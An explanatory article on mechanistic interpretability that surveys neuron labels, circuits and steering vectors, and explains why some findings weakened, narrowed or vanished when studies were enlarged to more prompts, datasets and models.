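# Interpretability findings that reversed or vanished in larger studies

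## What interpretability studies claim and what a larger study adds

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Developers design the training process that tunes a network's internal numbers, but they do not write the rules the network follows. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability researchers measure and alter those mechanisms and report what each part seems to do.

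Many interpretability studies rest on a few prompts, a single task or a single model. When researchers repeated some of these experiments on a larger scale, certain findings held, while others shrank, disappeared or changed sign. To judge such a case, readers need some knowledge of the methods and a clear understanding of what the original researchers claimed.

### Inside one prompt

A language model might receive the prompt "the opposite of hot is" and output "cold". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is any number the model computes while processing an input.

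Each layer has two kinds of parts, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head can bring information about "hot" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Neurons work within one position, and each neuron's activation is a single number. At the last position, the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the outputs of the layer's neurons and attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token it could output, and "cold" gets the highest probability.

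Several methods only read activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a prompt asks for an opposite or a synonym. It often yields a direction, a vector in activation space that is taken to represent a concept or task. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to a middle layer to show whether "cold" is already the top prediction there. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these items are easier to name than neurons. All of these methods can show that information is present, but the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

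To test what a model uses, researchers change its internal activity and see how its output changes. Ablation removes a component or replaces its output. If the model no longer completes "the opposite of hot is" with "cold" without a certain head, the head matters. If the answer stays the same, the head may still matter, because later components can partly make up for the loss, as Hu and colleagues point out. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher might run "the opposite of tall is", paste in one head's output from the "hot" run, and check whether the answer moves from "short" towards "cold". A circuit is a subset of components that its discoverers say carries out a behaviour.

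In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did a related experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Then they suppressed the dictionary items for size and switched on items for temperature, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

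A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change what the model does. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built such vectors from worked examples. They first averaged the activations at the last token of many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, while it processed a bare word with no examples. It produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To do better, they looked for the heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the example prompts, so that the examples no longer taught anything, patched in one head's average output from intact prompts, and computed:

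effect of a head = probability of the right answer with the patch − probability without it

The function vector for antonyms is the sum of the average outputs, on antonym prompts, of the ten attention heads with the largest average effect across tasks. It is a steering vector meant to make the model perform the task shown in the examples. In an illustration from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), a vector from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" makes the model answer "bad" to the bare prompt "good:". Over six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only words that the model gets right when given ten examples.

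### From "this model did" to "language models do"

A researcher who has traced how a model gets from "hot" to "cold" can make an existence claim, that this model works this way on these prompts, or a general claim, that language models find opposites this way. One sound demonstration settles the existence claim for good. The general claim also covers prompts and models that nobody has tested yet, so a larger study can show that it is false.

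Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept that even a closed commercial product can provide an existence proof. They ask for much more to support broader conclusions, and the conclusions they consider range from "the same model will do something comparable on similar data" to statements about language models in general.

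*Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a forum post about the running example, states its conclusion more broadly than its results. The author listed 54 pairs of opposites and calculated, from the weights of each attention head, which word on the list the head would promote for each input word. In 11 of 13 models, the author judged by eye that some head maps words to their opposites. The best head in one of them, Pythia-1b, got a little over 60% of the words right. The author then ablated heads one by one in the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads. Ablating those antonym heads generally had a large effect, but the top-scoring head mattered more than every other head in only two of the four models. The post concludes that antonym heads "are responsible for computing semantic opposites in transformer language models". That sentence also gives the range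 of model sizes, but it leaves out the word list and the mixed ablation result, and the title leaves out all three.

A finding about one model can come to read as a finding about language models in general without anyone writing anything false, because people drop qualifiers to shorten sentences. This habit is widespread. Most circuit analysis covers a single model, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, so a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically comes with no evidence about GPT-2 Medium or about a second training run of GPT-2 Small. They also criticize researchers who study models trained mostly on English but write "language models". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several axes of comparison for working out what should carry over from one model to the next.

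Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, collected the common gaps of this kind in a table, which sets the claim that readers take away against the scope of the evidence. In condensed form:

| Gap | Implied claim | Actual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Existence → uniqueness | This is *the* circuit behind the behaviour | One circuit produces matching output; others may do so too |
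| Correlation → causation | The feature brings about the behaviour | Feature and concept go together; a third factor may drive both |
| Decodability → model use | The model computes with the concept | A probe can read the concept from the activations |
| Local sensitivity → global causal role | The mechanism works beyond the tested prompts | The effect holds for specific inputs and may fail on others |
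| Subspace → direction | One direction encodes the concept | The probe found the most predictive direction in its data; the concept may need several |
| Sufficiency → necessity | The behaviour depends on this component | Intervening here is enough to produce the behaviour; other routes may exist |
| Low loss → identifiability | The method recovered the true circuit or factor | Many different solutions fit equally well |

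Of these gaps, a larger study most directly tests local sensitivity, because the remedy is to try more prompts. Size helps much less with some of the others. Even if a probe can decode "opposite" from the activations on ten million prompts, only an intervention could establish that the model uses that information.

Joshi and colleagues also had AI models grade 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the causal strength of the wording with what the method can support. The wording was too strong in 53.5% of cases, or 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the overstatement. The grades concern only the wording, and the team asks readers not to cite them as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

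### Six ways to enlarge a study

A follow-up study can add to the original along six lines, and many add along several at once.

- Inputs: other prompts for the same task. Researchers add word pairs, or new templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots to fill, so that "the opposite of hot is" also appears as "hot is the reverse of".
- Tasks: the same method applied to capitals, plurals or translation.
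- Models: other sizes, developers or architectures.
- Seeds: the same model trained again from a different random starting point. If a finding holds for one seed and fails for the next, it belongs to a particular training run.
- Samples: more data points of the same kind behind one statistic. The estimate becomes steadier, and some statistics also drift as the sample grows.
- Analysis settings: the choices between the raw activations and the published number, such as the layer, the score, or whether to compute a correlation over all tasks together or inside each one. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

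Some papers already include some of this wider testing. Todd and colleagues assembled over 40 tasks and used models of up to 70 billion parameters. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% accuracy with function vectors and no examples, compared with 57.5% on the six main tasks. When they rewrote the six tasks' prompts in 20 new templates, average accuracy was 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. The baseline there was 6.2%, so the effect is clearly real, but smaller and less consistent than the headline number suggests.

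### Four outcomes

A finding that does not survive enlargement intact can go wrong in four ways. The examples are invented.

- Reversed: the effect changes sign. A vector makes antonyms more frequent on 10 prompts and less frequent on 1,000.
- Vanished: researchers cannot tell the effect from zero or from a baseline. With 500 word pairs, ablating the "antonym head" does no more damage than ablating a random head.
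- Weakened: the effect shrinks. Steering adds 40 points of accuracy on common adjectives and 12 on a full dictionary.
- Narrowed: the effect holds only in a subset that one can state. The vector works as well as before on adjectives and does nothing for verbs.

Rerunning old data under many analysis settings counts as a case of this kind, because it produces results that the first team did not have. Correcting a coding bug does not count. If a script scored "cold" as wrong, the original number was false at its original size, and enlarging the study added nothing. A new argument about the same data does not count either. For example, the objection that a probe result never showed that the model uses the information may be correct, but it was equally correct on the day of publication.

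### Why first reports run high

We should expect some reported effects to shrink in larger studies, even when everyone has worked carefully. Suppose a steering vector raises accuracy on opposites by 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%. A hundred teams each test it on 50 prompts with the vector and 50 other prompts without it. With so few prompts, the measured gain has a standard error of about 10 points, so a team needs a gain of about 20 points to reach statistical significance at the 5% level. If teams publish only significant gains, about 17 of them publish, and their average gain is about 25 points. If every team had used 800 prompts per condition, about 98 would have published, with an average gain just over 10 points. Someone who read the 17 papers and then one 800-prompt study would conclude that the effect had weakened by more than half, although the vector and the model were the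 same throughout.

Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, used simulated clinical trials to measure how much significant results overstate true effects. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.13 at 80% power, 2.12 at 20% and 2.86 at 10%. Significant results with the wrong sign were rare, at 0.5% with 20% power and 5.5% with 10%. Luck and selection can therefore explain a weakened effect much more easily than a reversed one, which usually needs another explanation.

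Interpretability papers often select results by eye, without a significance test, but this doesn't prevent inflated effects. Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, notes that selecting on effect size can produce a pattern similar to that from selecting on significance. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that the published examples are successes. A researcher who ranks all 448 attention heads in GPT-J on a handful of prompts and reports the highest-scoring one has also selected partly for luck.

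A team will also overstate an effect, even with a decent sample, if it tries several analyses and reports the strongest result. Ioannidis took one simulated dataset of 250 people and varied which people to exclude, which variables to adjust for and how to settle five doubtful records. The odds ratio, a measure of association in which 1 means none, ranged from 1.48 to 2.88.

Tyner and 291 co-authors repeated studies from 164 social and behavioural science papers with new data. The average effect was a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the originals, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. The team says in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) that part of this drop was predictable because they had chosen only positive results to repeat.

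Inflated first reports can also cause later studies to miss real effects, as Ioannidis warns. In the steering example, a team that trusts the published gain of 25 points would plan for about 60 prompts per condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. The team would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the real gain of 10 points, so a null result would not justify saying the effect had vanished.

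## Neurons labelled from their strongest examples

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by running a dataset through the model, sorting the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and reading the top ten or so. If those inputs share a subject or a grammatical form, the researchers name the neuron after it. The method takes little work and nearly always produces a name. But the name is based on ten inputs out of perhaps 200,000, all from the same dataset, so the obvious way to enlarge such a study is to try a second dataset.

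### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled neurons from their strongest examples in BERT, an early Google language model. They used 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering benchmark, 203,736 passages sampled at random from Wikipedia as a whole, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs at a special opening token, a standard summary of the sentence. They call each number a neuron, although most other studies use the word for units inside a layer, and these numbers are entries of the residual stream after the last layer.

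Neuron 221's top sentences differed across three datasets, although the model was the same. On the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. On the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. The finding "neuron 221 detects song titles" therefore narrowed to Quora questions.

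To see how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which mixes all 768 numbers with random weights, or sentences picked at random. The two people who judged each set knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

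| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest scores on a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns in the top examples for random directions as often as in those for neurons, even though training is not expected to assign concepts to random directions. A coherent list of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

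The sample was small. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets, but their counts per dataset add up to the same totals, so the 25 seems to be the number of sentence sets, drawn from fewer than 25 different neurons. The gap between 80% and 14% is wide enough to hold even with fewer neurons, but the average of 2.5 patterns is less certain.

### Why top examples can share the wrong theme

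A hypothetical model describes every sentence with two numbers, the first of which is a neuron's value. In one dataset, questions about songs are near (5, 8) and questions about recipes near (2, 7). In another, reports of battles are near (5, −9) and reports of football transfers near (1, −8). The ten sentences with the highest neuron values are all about songs in the first dataset and all about battles in the second. The neuron's value is about 5 for both topics, and only the second number separates them. In BERT, two groups of sentences with the same value for neuron 221 can still differ in 767 other numbers.

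This can happen only if similar sentences lie close together, so that the top ten come from one cluster, and each dataset occupies its own region. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence of both in BERT. Top sentences that shared a pattern lay closer together in the full 768-dimensional space than top sentences that didn't, and a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. When the team compared pairs of datasets for each neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one dataset were higher than those from the other, so a researcher who had only the lower-scoring dataset would have missed the neuron's strongest inputs.

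Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest made up 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained after removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from an average of 0.56 per direction for one person to 1.6 for another.

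The team distinguishes three ways in which BERT could arrange a concept such as mathematics:

- Global: there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common, wherever one starts.
- Dataset-level: there is such a direction, but it works only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- Local: sentences about mathematics form a clump, and no direction leads to more and more of them.

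A list of ten mathematical sentences fits all three. To tell them apart, the team used whole datasets instead of the top ten sentences. They sorted each dataset by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. A random ordering would pass this test 1.7% of the time. Across 915 common words and all the neurons, about 27% of neuron-word pairs passed in a typical single dataset, but only 1.6% rose in all four datasets or fell in all four. If the trends were independent across datasets, those single-dataset rates would lead to a figure of about 0.06%, so BERT has some global directions. Still, roughly 94% of the steady trends in one dataset do not extend to all four.

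These findings come from one model and mainly its last layer, though an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a later study of several language models, also found that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept respond to others. Different concepts tended to activate a neuron in different ranges that overlapped little. If that is typical, someone who looks only at a neuron's top examples sees only the concept with the highest range.

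### Neurons that respond to one class of image

Even a correct label does not show that the network needs the neuron. Researchers who study image classifiers have long known of neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as cats, and many used them to explain how a network recognises things. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked whether these neurons matter more than others. They scored each neuron as follows:

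selectivity = (mean activation for its favourite class − mean for all other classes) / (sum of the two means)

A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1.

They then ablated neurons one at a time in three networks and measured the damage. In two of these networks, a "neuron" was a feature map, a group of units that respond to the same pattern at every position in the image. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing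 others.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou et al., 2018), a follow-up study, found that removing one neuron can hurt accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Another follow-up that year removed many neurons together and concluded that selectivity helps a little. The results disagree partly because neurons can be redundant. If five neurons all detect cats, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Ablation is also done after training, so it can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons.

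Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. A network normally learns by reducing its classification error. They added a term for the average selectivity of its neurons:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The added term penalizes selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. The researchers trained networks from 20 random seeds at each setting. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the added term. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 20 and lose only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at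 the smallest positive α, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

The penalty on selectivity might only have spread the network's cat detector over several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the most selective combination of neurons they could find, and its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew. So these networks can classify images well with far less selectivity than they normally learn. The experiments cover only one general type of image classifier.

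The selective neurons in a finished network may be left over from early training, when they were useful. Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed selectivity through training and found that it matters for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the data. It can hardly be essential even then, because Leavitt and Morcos mostly applied their penalty on selectivity from the start of training, and some of their networks improved.

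### The dispute of late 2026

By the early 2020s, most interpretability researchers believed that single neurons commonly respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. This view led researchers to train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

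In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original examples, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that both have. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer, but he counts 99–100% as easily interpretable in the retrained version.

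For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary count from Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Two evaluations from 2023 found far fewer interpretable neurons. In one, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The other, from a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

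It is hard to say how much of the change comes from the models, because the tools and definitions changed too. A neuron that is positive for chess and negative for tax law would count as two clean poles if the signs were separated, but as one mixed neuron otherwise. Cammarata acknowledges that other choices also affect the count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so the number of jobs it has depends on how far down the list of activations one reads and on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees a single concept growing offshoots, while someone who saw only the final neuron might record two unrelated concepts. Counting more neurons won't settle that disagreement unless both sides first agree on a rule for what counts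 as one job.

Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, newsroomamerica.com reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

A more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, with Cammarata as a coauthor), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. The team grouped each neuron's activations by the components that drive it and the components that use its output. Most neurons had a single group or one that clearly dominated, though the team says some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they mix concepts. Given a neuron's description, a model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.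 This is a fairly easy test, which the song label for BERT's neuron 221 might pass on Quora, because most questions there have nothing to do with songs. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter. If a model barely uses them, a label based only on a neuron's strongest activations loses little. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the study from one model to 23 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring the share of neurons each model must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. That share was 7.8% in the original study, but 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. Even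 in the original model, it was about 18% under the original rule once the count included a block of neurons that is always active. These results weaken the sparsity finding. The claim that 90% of poles have one main job is separate, and inneratom-ai plans to test it next.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. When a neuron inside a layer activates, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires both for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, though the inputs themselves seem unrelated. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

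Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts cases, not neurons, so a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different cases. The finding is consistent with the older observation that some neurons, such as the "John" neuron, fire on unrelated inputs, but it weakens the inference that a neuron with mixed inputs has a mixed function. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by both inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

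None of these counts repeats the BERT experiment. Shone and Dunlap list it among the reasons why researchers moved away from neurons, but the 768 numbers that Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled were entries of the residual stream, while the neurons of the 2026 studies are units inside layers, so both results could be right. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to be packed together in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more.

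## Mechanisms found on one set of prompts

The evidence for circuits is stronger than the evidence for neuron labels, because researchers find circuits by intervening in the model as well as reading its activations. But researchers often create the prompts for these interventions by filling a few sentence patterns with different words. Results can agree across a thousand such prompts and still provide little evidence about how the model handles the same task when it is worded differently.

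### Names in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most studied circuits, which performs indirect object identification in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The team built its prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

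They scored the model by its logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. At a difference of 0 the two names are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds for "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7. Over 100,000 prompts the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

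To find the heads responsible, the team worked backwards from the output. They gave each prompt a partner with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which has no right answer. Then they copied one head's activation from the partner into the original run, but only along its direct route to the output, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Once they knew which heads affect the output directly, they used the same method to find the earlier heads that influence those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. The main ones work in this order:

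- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before. Induction heads, which rely on previous token heads, detect the repetition by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt and turn the next heads' attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

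Together these heads amount to a simple algorithm that lists the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Of the other two classes, negative name movers lower the score of the right name, and backup name movers take over when researchers ablate the regular ones. Ablating all the regular name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

The team then tested the circuit in isolation, replacing the output of everything outside it with an average over three-name prompts from the same template. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. This one reached 87% of the model's logit difference. A circuit is complete if ablating some of its heads has the same effect in the circuit as in the full model. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads, but when the team searched for the combinations that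 made the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A circuit is minimal if every head contributes. Every head in this one did, though some contributed little more than 1%.

### The same task in other sentences

If GPT-2 Small drops every name that occurs twice, it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. So detecting duplicates matters, but dropping repeated names doesn't explain how the model still got most of these prompts right.

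Wang and colleagues had run only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit too, on 200 prompts of each type:

| Times the right name occurs | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original pattern) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
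| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better on the new prompts than the full model it came from, although it should have failed according to the algorithm. The way the circuit was tested caused this result. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads but none from a second "Mary". Testing the circuit in isolation means replacing everything outside it with averages, which removes the information those heads would have received about the second "Mary". The heads can then detect only "John" as a duplicate, so the circuit always suppresses "John", the incorrect answer. One of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to the second "John" in the isolated circuit.

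Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for prompts with two Marys and 20 more for prompts with three. These circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, respectively. The team considers this strong generalization, which is fair for the heads, but the algorithm explains only prompts that repeat a single name. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. It does better when the right name comes first, and one early head mostly attends to whichever name came first.

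Even on the original pattern, a circuit that does well on average can fail badly on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which circuits do worst. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 partner prompts, which supplied the replacement activations, and compared the circuit's output with the model's on all million pairs. The KL divergence between the two is 0 when they give every next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. For the name circuit it averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the model's top answer was "Tiffany" while the circuit's was "them".

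Because "kiss" and "necklace" often appear in the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The evidence is thin, since the dataset has only eight objects and the main prompt's object is a basketball in four of the ten worst pairs. The test was also harsher than the original, because the partner prompts could differ in place and object as well as in names. When the partner prompts differed only in names, the average fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. On one such pair, the model answered "Stephen", while the circuit predicted "Jacob", the giver, with high confidence.

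A circuit for another task, completing sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, did much better. With closely matched partners, its divergence never exceeded 0.60. In its ten worst cases, its most likely answers were all still valid years.

### New labels for the answers

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small. They examined how it picks the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice question once it has worked out which answer is right. They found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 blocks of neurons) that directly raise the score of the right letter. Patching all 45 into a run on a different question recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the heads, called "correct letter"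 heads, attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with key vectors computed at earlier positions to determine where to attend. For the correct letter heads, the team could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels.

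So the team changed the prompts. Replacing line breaks with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did dropping the introductory sentence. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, patching the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of prediction error. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but Chinchilla did badly on those prompts, so there was little performance to explain. The "place in a list" account therefore explains only part of what these heads do. Some of the information they use carries over to other letters, and some is specific to A, B, C and D. The team suggests Chinchilla may have seen far more lists with those labels in training.

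### Different circuits, same behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding a different circuit on new prompts means that the model solves those prompts in a different way. They studied five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model reads a run of random words, then sees the first five again and must output the word that followed them. The team drew the words from four bands, ranging from rare to common in the training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. In each condition they ran an automated search three times, each time on freshly drawn words. The search removes every connection between components that barely affects the output, and the remaining connections form the circuit. Five models, five conditions and three runs gave 75 circuits.

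In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections. Circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search. The team then added the connections found in only one condition to the core common to all five. Depending on the model, these connections improved performance on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core common to most conditions gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

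The team checked whether the results were similar only because the tests could not detect separate mechanisms. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that the same tests detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results to the copying task. The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable: in the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but only 71.7% in the other direction. The team attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They did not look for specialization inside a component, where the bands might still differ.

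The name task raises the same problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others, who found systematically different circuits for different templates in GPT-2 Small and two other models, but did not test whether each circuit works on the other templates. Without that test, finding a new circuit on new prompts does not show that the old one was wrong.

### Same circuit, different tasks

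Even if nearly the same circuit appears on every prompt for one task, it might also appear for any other task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they picked out the 10% of components (attention heads or whole blocks of neurons) with the highest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components picked on at least half of its prompts.

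By this measure the circuits were consistent: in the median case, 88.6% of the components picked on a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. To see whether they were also specific, Li and Subramani computed:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

On average, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points. A second method of scoring components gave 78.4% and an average gap of 5.4 points.

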